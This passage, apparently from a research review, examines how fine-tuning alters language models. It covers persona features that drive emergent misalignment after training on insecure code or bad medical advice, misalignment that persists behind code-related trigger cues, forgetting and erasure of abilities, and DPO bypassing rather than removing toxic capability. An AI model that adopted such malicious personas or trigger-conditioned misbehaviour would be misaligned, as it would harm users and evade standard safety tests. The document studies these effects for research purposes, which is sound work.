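| Helpful assistant | Activity falls | Often has little effect | Reduces misalignment |

The third column shows that lowering a helpful-assistant feature in a normal model often does little harm, perhaps because no malicious persona is active enough to take over. OpenAI therefore describes the persona features as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. On this account, emergent misalignment consists of some features becoming more active and others less active, and correcting either change can restore the old behaviour.

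*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four openly available models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, raising the activity of a feature related to the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

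A large change in a feature is weak evidence that it matters. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how far a feature had shifted and how strongly steering with it affected behaviour. Steering with random features from among the 200 that had shifted most almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. Steering can also exaggerate a feature's role. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. This result shows what the feature can do under strong steering, but not how much it contributed to the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

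Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed the first problem by estimating each feature's contribution to particular answers. Let a be the model's state on a token of the prompt, ā its average state over many prompts, and g the gradient of the loss on a given answer. The estimated contribution of a feature with direction d is

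−(g · d) · ((a − ā) · d)

A feature's estimated effect on an answer is large when the feature is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely. Comparing these estimates for misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts revealed more features that could control misalignment than ranking features by their change in activity did. The top feature, linked to provocative and extreme language, was also the top feature in a separate model that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. Making a single concept more active can therefore produce two faults that look unrelated.

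### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Whether fine-tuning uses the persona also depends on how many ways the training can change the weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter, a cheaper and very common method, keeps each original matrix W fixed and learns an addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the addition can write to at most r directions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B with the same data. The table gives the share of all the instruction-tuned model's answers that were both coherent and misaligned, with r set to 32.

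| Fine-tuning data | Low-rank adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

With insecure code, only the adapter produced broad misalignment. This result held in four of five repetitions, and in the fifth, neither method had an effect. With bad medical advice, both methods produced broad misalignment.

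Drake and Eberstadt propose that an adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens the persona instead, which takes less capacity, whereas full fine-tuning can build the separate mechanism. They suggest that bad medical advice is already so close to general misbehaviour that a model learns both together. In support of the capacity explanation, the share of misaligned answers after training on insecure code fell from 10.4% with adapters of rank 1 to 1.3% with rank 64. The larger adapters also fitted the training data more closely, though, so rank may not be the only cause.

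They also measured how the training loss changed when they pushed the original model towards the persona. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code, so the persona made those answers easier to produce. But the slope was −0.37 for secure code, which does not cause misalignment, so most of the benefit had little to do with harmful intent.

The internal measurements are a problem for the claim that the persona becomes more active everywhere. On the answers Drake and Eberstadt used to find the persona direction, the adapter moved the model towards it and full fine-tuning moved the model away. On a separate set of ordinary answers, both methods moved the instruction-tuned model away, full fine-tuning more so, which means the adapter's effect depended on the text. Wang and colleagues' main comparison has a related limitation, since it used prompts chosen because they might elicit misbehaviour.

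The persona also accounts for only part of the misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing random directions had no such effect. Steering models away from the persona during training raised the rate from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated by pushing harder towards the persona, and that this extra push remained once the steering stopped.

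### Which recoveries the view predicts

If behaviour has changed because concepts are too active or not active enough, correcting their activity should restore the original behaviour without any training. The steering experiments confirm this for emergent misalignment.

A little further training should also reverse the change, even on an unrelated subject, if it moves the same concepts back. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 updates of four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The model retrained on health advice was more likely than the other to keep writing insecure code, as expected if the broad change and the narrow skill are partly separate.

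Such retraining may not simply reverse the original change, for two reasons. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length between the datasets. And Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could persist in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations. These models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code.

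Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked it to format them as Python strings. A shift that is equal in all contexts can't explain this difference. The model seems to have learned from the benign data when to use the persona, much as Slocum and colleagues' models learned from the tag when to mention an implanted fact.

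If the salience view is right, a prompt that strongly evokes a weakened concept should also bring back the old behaviour, because the prompt's effect adds to the constant shift. Dubiński and colleagues found that trigger prompts can revive misalignment, but this does not show whether a prompt can revive the helpful assistant in a model that is misaligned everywhere.

None of these experiments tests whether a lost skill or a forgotten fact can be recovered. A misaligned model that recommends robbing a bank gives a different answer than before, but it can probably still suggest freelance work. The closest evidence on abilities is Minder and colleagues' finding that restoring activity along δ improved the prediction of ordinary text in two models, but we can't tell from an average loss which abilities improved. A direct test would be to take a model that had stopped writing French, reverse the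 average shift in its activity and check whether it wrote French again.

It is also uncertain whether the other personas survive harmful training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that such training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes adding a training objective that preserves how the base model answers questionnaires as each character. If the assistant still became malicious with this objective while the other characters stayed distinct, the training could have changed which persona the model favours without damaging the rest.

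## The erasure view, on which representations are lost slowly

The erasure view holds that fine-tuning eventually removes the representations behind an old ability, whereas the views described so far assume that the ability survives. Luo and colleagues found that networks stopped showing a behaviour early in fine-tuning, but the representations behind it lasted far longer before disappearing.

### An artificial grammar

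To track what a network keeps, Luo and colleagues needed data whose hidden structure they knew completely. They used the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that builds each sequence as a tree. It starts from one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair. After four rounds, the sequence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol has six possible pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the whole tree. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many for a small network to memorise.

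The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in these sequences. They then deleted three of the six synonyms of every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. The new data leave out the deleted rules, as English-only training leaves out French, but contain no examples that mark them as wrong.

Luo and colleagues measured generation by counting what share of the nodes in the trees of sequences the network produced used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, about half of the nodes did.

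To measure representations, they took a sequence made with kept rules and replaced one pair in its tree with a deleted synonym. The hidden symbol stays the same, so a network that still treats the two pairs as synonyms should reach almost the same internal state. The overlap between the two states is

q = (1/d) · average of h(x)·h(x′)

where x and x′ are the two sequences and h is the network's final state, with each of its d coordinates standardised. A value near 1 means that the network treats the deleted pair like its kept synonyms. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the symbol itself with a different one, which shows how low q falls when the network sees two unrelated symbols.

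They also tested whether the network could still use deleted rules when reading. In these test sequences, every rule leading to the last token was a kept one, but the rest of the tree used deleted rules. The task resembles reading a French passage and continuing it in English.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

The share of deleted rules in the network's output fell from one half to nearly zero at every level. It fell first for the rules closest to the tokens and last for those at the root of the tree. The time this took grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of synonyms kept and ℓ is the level. With three synonyms kept, the root takes about five times as long as the lowest level.

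All this time, q stayed close to 1. The network even became better at predicting kept continuations after deleted rules, and came close to the best possible score. Both measures got worse only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time. The three levels the researchers probed also began to degrade together, although pretraining had built them one after another.

For most of the run, then, the network no longer produced the deleted rules but could still interpret them. Luo and colleagues suggest that when researchers recover a suppressed ability from a language model, the model is in this intermediate period. If so, suppression and erasure can be two stages of the same training.

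Prompting did not bring the deleted rules back, even during the intermediate period. When Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, it almost always continued with kept ones. This is weak evidence against recovery through prompts in general, because the grammar chooses each rule independently. Even in pretraining, a deleted rule in the first half never made another one more likely, whereas in ordinary text a French passage makes more French likely.

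### Why the two speeds differ

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing a steady push on the weights from accumulated noise. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update so that a weight moves by about η, the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If every update pushes a weight the same way, its distance from the start after t steps is

D ≈ ηt, so t ≈ D/η

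If the updates point randomly up or down, they partly cancel. The squares of independent steps add up, so D² ≈ η²t, which gives

D ≈ η√t, so t ≈ D²/η²

Suppose a steady push removes a behaviour after 1,000 steps, and noise removes its representations after 100,000 steps. Cutting the learning rate to a third then makes the behaviour last 3 times as long and the representations 9 times as long.

| Learning rate | Behaviour disappears after | Representations disappear after |
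|---|---|---|
| η | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| η/3 | 3,000 steps | 900,000 steps |

A lower learning rate therefore widens the period in which the behaviour is gone but the representations remain. A learning rate that falls during training has a similar effect. Under the noise account, the drift depends on the sum of the squared learning rates, and if the rate falls linearly to zero, that sum is a third of what it would be if the rate stayed constant.

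The researchers tested these predictions at learning rates (η) of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. Multiplying the number of steps by η made the generation curves match, and multiplying it by η² made the representation curves match. Swapping the two scalings broke the match. Late in training, the distance from the pretrained weights grew roughly as √t, as expected from accumulated noise.

Earlier work had shown that noise can change representations without changing performance. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, found that random sampling of training examples is enough to cause such drift. Many different settings of the weights can solve a task equally well. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) describes how training corrects movement away from these solutions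 but not movement between them. The network therefore drifts among them, at a rate proportional to η² as long as some noise remains once it has solved the task.

In the grammar experiment, the fine-tuning data never require the network to interpret a deleted rule. The network can fit the data equally well with or without this ability, so nothing prevents its weights from drifting until the ability is lost.

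### Testing the noise explanation

Training keeps pushing the deleted rules down long after they have stopped appearing, but this continued suppression does not cause the representations to decay. Luo and colleagues removed it by changing the loss to exclude any wrong token whose score was more than 8 below the highest, a gap that makes a token about 3,000 times less likely than the top one. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but q fell along the same curve as before.

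They also tried two ways of controlling the drift directly. One pulled each weight θ back towards its pretrained value θ₀ at every step, and the other was weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

Weight decay and a pull towards the pretrained weights each take about 1/(ηλ) steps to have their full effect, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay or pull. This is 100,000 steps if η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. Neither changed how quickly the network stopped generating deleted rules. A strong pull preserved the representations for the whole run while the network went on avoiding the deleted rules, so suppression needs only a small change in the weights. Weight decay moves the network away from its pretrained weights, so the representations disappeared sooner when 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time noise would have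 taken to erase them.

Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values during fine-tuning reduces forgetting in larger language models but doesn't stop it. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about invented authors and measured the average change in their scores on four general benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: old benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: old benchmarks |
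|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| Pull towards pretrained weights | 83.5% | −5.4 points | 82.8% | −6.4 points |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points | 69.5% | −1.4 points |
| Learning rate adapted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 points | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

The last method comes from a bound that Prashant and colleagues prove. If L is the current training loss, a single step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

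C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. They therefore made the learning rate proportional to 1/√L, so that it is low at first, when the loss is high, and rises as the model learns. This removed most of the forgetting without slowing the new learning much, which suggests that the early updates did most of the damage. The benchmark scores depend on the models' outputs, so these losses look more like fast suppression than slow drift.

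### Relearning after longer fine-tuning

If representations disappear late, a network should relearn the deleted rules quickly at first and more slowly after more fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues retrained the grammar network on the full grammar from many points in fine-tuning, and counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of its output at a given level.

During the intermediate period, the network relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them, with the largest advantage at the root. The advantage shrank as fine-tuning went on. After the longest fine-tuning, the network still relearned the root faster than a new network would have learned it, but relearned the other levels more slowly.

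The lowest level was slower to relearn from every starting point. A new network learns it within a few steps, whereas the fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression. Relearning also began to slow while a linear probe could still read the symbols behind deleted rules almost perfectly, because fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a network has lost its representations. These results come from a single training run.

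### English, French and Turkish

Luo and colleagues ran similar tests on their English-French model, a transformer with 34 million parameters. They had pretrained it on web documents whose sentences switched at random between the two languages, using machine translation to supply the missing versions.

During the English-only fine-tuning, the model stopped writing French well before 100 steps. The researchers also compared its internal state after a French sentence with its state after the same words in random order. The two states became much more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was losing its representations of French sentences. At about the same point, it became worse at predicting English after a French passage. Later, it predicted almost as well after unrelated French sentences as after relevant ones, so the content of the French was barely helping its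 predictions.

Relearning also slowed at the same stage. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately when it was trained on both languages again. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed almost as much training as a model trained only on English from the start. Both of these models still learned French faster than an untrained network, since training on English helps with learning French. The results were similar when the researchers removed English instead of French, and when they replaced French with Turkish, whose grammar is much less like that of English.

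This is good evidence that a model can lose a language rather than just stop using it. The loss also came early, at 100 steps, when the model had trained on about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used in pretraining.

The evidence that noise caused the loss is weaker. Luo and colleagues don't report a comparison of learning rates for this model, which was the main test in the grammar experiment. Weight decay is an unlikely cause, because it would have needed about 170,000 steps to have its full effect, and runs without it gave similar results. But English training could also have overwritten French directly, through the kind of interference between similar representations that Kaplan and colleagues found for facts.

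Much larger models can also deteriorate quickly when training leaves out a language. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B lost some abilities within the first few steps of training on another language without English. Its weights also moved further than when the data included English. A low-rank adapter kept the weights closer to their starting point and preserved the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, but it barely improved performance in the new language. The lost abilities were observed in the model's output, so the losses may reflect suppression, erasure or both.

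Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned existing Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files they had rewritten to use a single style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar gap between behaviour and representations in only some cases. The two timescales are therefore well established in small networks that the researchers trained themselves, but not yet in large pretrained models.

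### What the theory leaves open

Luo and colleagues can only partly explain the fast timescale. Their theory assumes that fine-tuning changes how the network uses its features but leaves the features themselves alone. The first update then changes each token's score in proportion to the difference between its probability under the new data and under the old. For a rule at level ℓ, the typical size of this difference is

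√[(1/v)(1/k^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ)]

where v is the number of symbols, m the original number of synonyms and k the number kept. The difference shrinks roughly as 1/k^(ℓ/2), so if a weaker signal takes proportionally longer to act, the theory gives the observed pattern. The match is approximate. In the main experiment, the full expression makes the root about 3.8 times as slow as the lowest level, whereas the simpler rule that fits the data makes it 5.2 times as slow.

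The assumption also fails above the lowest level. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of the network, whose features cannot change. The approximation stopped using the lowest-level deleted rules at the right time but was too slow to stop using the higher-level ones. Some features must therefore change even during fast suppression, although the network still represents deleted and kept synonyms similarly. There is not yet a theory of how this works at higher levels.

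*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of when fine-tuning reuses old features and when it keeps changing them. It studies diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature passes through its own weight in each of two layers. Many solutions can fit the fine-tuning data, and training selects the one with the lowest total penalty. Let b be the strength of a feature after fine-tuning and p its strength after pretraining. The penalty depends on the size of the weights before training and has three extreme forms.

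| Cost of using a feature | Result |
|---|---|
| b²/∣p∣ | Fine-tuning reuses pretrained features with little change |
| ∣b∣ | Fine-tuning learns a small set of features, whatever pretraining found |
| b² | Fine-tuning neither reuses old features nor favours a small set |

In between, the penalty behaves locally like ∣b∣^r · ∣p∣^s, with r between 1 and 2 and s between −1 and 0. Anguita and colleagues prove that r + s is never below 1. A network that relies fully on its pretrained features (s = −1) must therefore have r = 2, so it has no bias toward using a small set of features. A compromise is possible in networks whose early layers start with smaller weights, which can both reuse their features and keep refining them. In tests, starting an image classifier this way improved its learning on new classes.

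Such networks may also be more likely to lose old abilities, because their features keep changing during fine-tuning. The theory doesn't test this, since it measures performance only on the new task. It also assumes training without noise, so the change it describes has a different source from the slow drift in the grammar experiment.

### Forgetting in reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work. Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often does less damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning caused negligible loss of instruction-following in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, the circuit advantage of reinforcement learning appeared even though the trained model's outputs were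 not clearly closer to the original model's.

But a model can also forget during reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied group relative policy optimisation, in which a problem provides no training signal if the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. A problem the model has mastered therefore stops influencing training, and the model can drift away from the solution. If it drifts so far that it never produces a right answer, the problem can't provide a signal again.

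To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used supervised training to train two copies of each model on them, one with the answers in their original order and one with the answers shuffled. For each problem, they measured how far the model's success rate had fallen from its earlier best.

The original order led to more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming problems, the average fall was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. The model could solve 71.2% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts with the original order, compared with 77.6% with the shuffled one. Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training reduced forgetting in every case.

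These measurements don't show whether the models lost any representations. A model that no longer answers correctly may still have all the representations required to do so, even if further training of the same kind can't restore the behaviour.

### How much ordinary post-training forgets

Most studies of forgetting train a model on one narrow task after another, which may exaggerate how much a base model forgets when developers turn it into an assistant. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies of language models and classes the forgetting in seven as high. The researchers then compared almost 30 pairs of widely used models before and after a stage of further training, and found much less forgetting.

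They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and wrongly after it. Average scores can hide these losses, because a newly learned fact cancels out a forgotten one. The researchers also corrected for guessing. If a model's accuracy is a before training and b after it, and each question has k options, chance alone should turn this share of answers from right to wrong:

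[(1 − a)/(k − 1)] · (1 − b)

If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, about 2% of all questions would be expected to go from right to wrong through guessing alone. After subtracting this share, Harmon and colleagues call forgetting moderate if it affects 10% to 20% of questions.

| Further training | Forgetting | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Higher in mathematics models |
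| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate | Peaks in culture and general knowledge |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low | High for culture; widespread in Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct |
| Reasoning training from an assistant, little data | Low | None reported |
| Reasoning training from an assistant, much data | Mixed | Consistently high in models trained narrowly on code |

Even these figures may overstate the loss of knowledge. Some models trained on code answered ordinary questions with a program that contained the answer, and were marked wrong because the test accepted only a letter. Giving the models a few worked examples removed much of the apparent forgetting. Harmon and colleagues point out that they can't use their measure to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that a model no longer produces in the expected form.

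Tests of knowledge can also miss other kinds of damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven existing assistants with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and tested them on a much wider range of abilities. After legal training, the largest model, from the Qwen family, scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. Llama models lost up to 29.4% on the multilingual tests after instruction tuning.

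The kind of training mattered more than the size of the model. In a matched comparison, instruction tuning reduced scores by an average of 12.7%, and direct preference optimisation by less than 3%. Preference training after instruction tuning also reversed some of the losses. In Llama models, it shrank the drop in instruction-following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

That recovery suggests that the models had kept much of the ability, although they may have relearned some of it from the preference data. The multilingual losses are more likely to be erasure, given how quickly the small bilingual model lost its French. But Thede and colleagues tested only the models' outputs, and suppression could have produced the same scores.

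## Whether the change is one local component or many small ones

If the suppression view is right, researchers should be able to find a small part of the network whose removal restores a lost ability. The loss may instead come from thousands of tiny shifts, or from a change in how the network uses circuits it already had, which would fit the reweighting view. Toxic language is a common test case because it is easy to score and developers routinely train models to avoid it.

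A change can be small because it occupies few places, such as one layer or a handful of neurons, or because it has a simple form, such as one direction added throughout the network. Palit and colleagues found a shift of the second kind in OLMo, which a search for a few responsible neurons would have missed.

### Preference training and toxicity

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. Let P be the tuned model's probability for the preferred response divided by the original model's, and let N be the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss for one pair is

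log(1 + (N/P)^β)

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as P grows relative to N, whether the preferred response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. The constant β determines how far the model must move from the original to reduce the loss by a given amount. If β is 0.1, P/N must reach about 22,000 to bring the loss down to 0.31. The comparison with the original model serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

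Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, less toxic. They analysed its feed-forward layers neuron by neuron. Each neuron has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the layer's output is

Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

The key determines how active the neuron is when the internal state is h, and the value is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and selected the 128 values closest to the probe's direction. The closest ones raised the probability of insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the model's final state cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

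Training the model on 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences reduced toxicity to 0.208 while hardly changing the toxic neurons' keys and values. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. But the states that reached the toxic neurons had shifted just far enough to match the toxic keys less well, so the neurons became less active.

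The shift came from many neurons in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, but GPT-2's activation function gives them a slightly negative activity instead of zero. Training moved their values a little in the direction opposite to the shift, and multiplying by the negative activity reversed that direction. Each neuron contributed almost nothing, but together they moved the state away from the toxic keys.

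To test this account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons in the tuned model by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before tuning, and the model did not get worse at predicting ordinary text. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic capability instead of removing it, a conclusion that resembles the null-space account of safety training.

The experiment is good evidence that the toxic neurons still work, but weaker evidence about what DPO changed, because amplifying toxic neurons might make any model more toxic. Scaling the same keys in the original model would have been a useful control.

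### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether quieter toxic neurons could account for the drop in toxicity. In the original model, they set the activity of selected neurons to its average level after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, this change should reproduce most of its effect.

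Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity from fine-tuning, depending on the model. The effect was largest in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had studied.

Yang and colleagues then looked at all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half wrote less in the toxic direction, and the rest wrote more. The researchers divided the neurons that wrote less into four groups, by whether a neuron's value pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity had been positive or negative. Among these, neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active and those pointing away became more active. Patching all four groups had a far larger effect than patching the toxic neurons alone.

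| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The four groups exceeded the full effect of DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and reproduced about 85% of it in Llama and 94% in Gemma. However, they are not a small component, since in Llama they contain 239,460 neurons, about half of the total. It is unsurprising that they can outdo DPO, because Yang and colleagues chose neurons that had moved away from toxicity and left out those that had moved towards it.

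In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues used only the original model's activity, changing it in 55% of neurons by just 1%, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, although its outputs overlapped somewhat less with the reference text. Many tiny shifts can therefore be enough to match DPO's reduction in toxicity, if they are coordinated.

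The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they intervened on different models to answer different questions. Lee and colleagues amplified toxic neurons in the tuned model, which tests whether those neurons can still produce toxic text. Yang and colleagues reduced the activity of such neurons in the original model, which tests how much of the drop in toxicity comes from that reduction. Amplifying a few neurons can be enough to bring toxicity back even if reducing their activity explains little of the drop. Both studies also found that the weight changes were small and widespread.

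In this case, the capability to produce toxic text survives even though no compact component blocks it, which fits reweighting better than the original idea of a wrapper. Yang and colleagues infer that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring toxicity back, but their experiments don't establish this. If avoiding toxic text depends on thousands of neurons, damaging a few might make little difference.

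### When training produces a local change

Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes across the network because it compares the model with the original during training, whereas Jain and colleagues found wrappers after training without such a comparison. But a KL penalty for diverging from the original model restricts only the output probabilities, so one large local change could satisfy it just as well.

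The evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports that supervised fine-tuning concentrated new behaviour in a small set of attention heads, while reinforcement learning spread it across many. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning update as many tiny, widely spread shifts, with every weight moving by less than 1% of the standard deviation of the base model's weights. But in studies by Palit and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, supervised training changed networks throughout.

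Whether fine-tuning changes one component or many may depend more on what is needed to fit the training examples than on the algorithm. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes adapters that taught a model to write short descriptions of teaching. Between 75% and 93% of the squared size of the update was in the output projection, the last matrix before the token scores. The model had mostly memorised its training phrases, and 748 of its 750 test descriptions were word-for-word copies of them. With training that preserved variety, the output projection's share fell to between 66% and 80%, and in one case to 41%. If changing the output projection is enough to fit the data, training may change little else.

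The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports that training random subsets of weights barely altered a model's predictions, even when those weights moved about as far as the weights in more effective subsets. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026), only about 4% to 6% of the channels in the top 1% by weight change were also in the top 1% by difference in activity, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

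Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, show how a change can be simple without being local. They trained low-rank adapters on 18 models and split each adapter's contribution to a matrix's output into two parts:

ΔW h = ΔW μ + ΔW (h − μ)

Here μ is the average input to the matrix, so the first part is a constant vector and the second varies with the text. Across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning. When Gröger and colleagues instead removed the constant part, 61% of the improvement remained.

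These shares add up to more than 100% because either part can produce most of the gain without the other. An experimenter who only removed the constant part might conclude that it mattered little, while one who only tested it in isolation might think it was almost the whole mechanism. For behaviours such as answering in a given language or persona, the constant part mattered more. It kept 88% of the gain on its own, and removing it left 33%.

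A constant push in every layer is close to the salience view's account of persona features. But Gröger and colleagues measured what models gained from fine-tuning, so their results do not show that a constant push also explains what models lose.

### Where a difference shows up and where it comes from

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, argues that preference training acts mainly through a narrow band of middle layers. For 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, Chaudhury copied internal states, one layer at a time, from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into its base model. The copied states made the base model favour the preferred responses, and the effect was largest in the middle layers.

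The experiment shows where the difference between the models most influences the output, and only for one pair of small models. It does not show that training changed only the middle layers, because the state at layer 8 includes the earlier layers' contributions, so copying it also transfers their changes.

If giving a tuned model the base model's state at some layer restores the old behaviour, the relevant change may lie before that layer, or the later layers may be unable to overcome the old state. Because of this ambiguity, Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, copied states in both directions between the base and tuned models. Some behaviours switched at similar depths either way, but others needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove. So a behaviour that one intervention can remove may still depend on changes in much of the network.

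*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced a behaviour to a few components, though its change after training lies outside them. Models often abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the user suggests a wrong one. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, resetting eight attention heads to the activity they had without the suggestion undid 69% to 92% of these switches, while resetting eight random heads undid at most 8%.

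Training does not appear to have altered how those heads work. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the heads into the tuned model, it gave in to suggestions about as often as before. The heads already existed in the base models, most of which also followed such suggestions in plain text.

Gupta and colleagues then compared two stages of training in Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Suggested answers influenced the models more after the final stage, reinforcement learning, than after the DPO stage before it. The researchers ran each version of a model with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the suggested answer. This moved the influence of a suggestion 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

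Reinforcement learning therefore made the model rely more on an existing circuit, largely by changing where the middle layers attend. The weights responsible may be in earlier layers, however, because attention patterns depend on the states those layers produce.

### Pretraining order and selective refusal

Whether fine-tuning can make a local change may also depend on how the network organised its abilities beforehand. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested this with two conflicting tasks in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. A small two-layer transformer saw four strings of five symbols, each followed by an answer, and then had to answer for a fifth string. The answer was always the first symbol in one task ("kqzbn" gave "k") and the last in the other ("oebmq" gave "q"). The task was not labelled, so the network had to infer it from the four examples.

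In balanced pretraining, half the sequences came from each task throughout. In imbalanced pretraining, the share of copy-last sequences started at 90% and fell gradually to 50%. All 100 networks with imbalanced pretraining learned to solve new examples of both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 with balanced pretraining did. The other 78 kept improving on their training data but did not learn the general rule.

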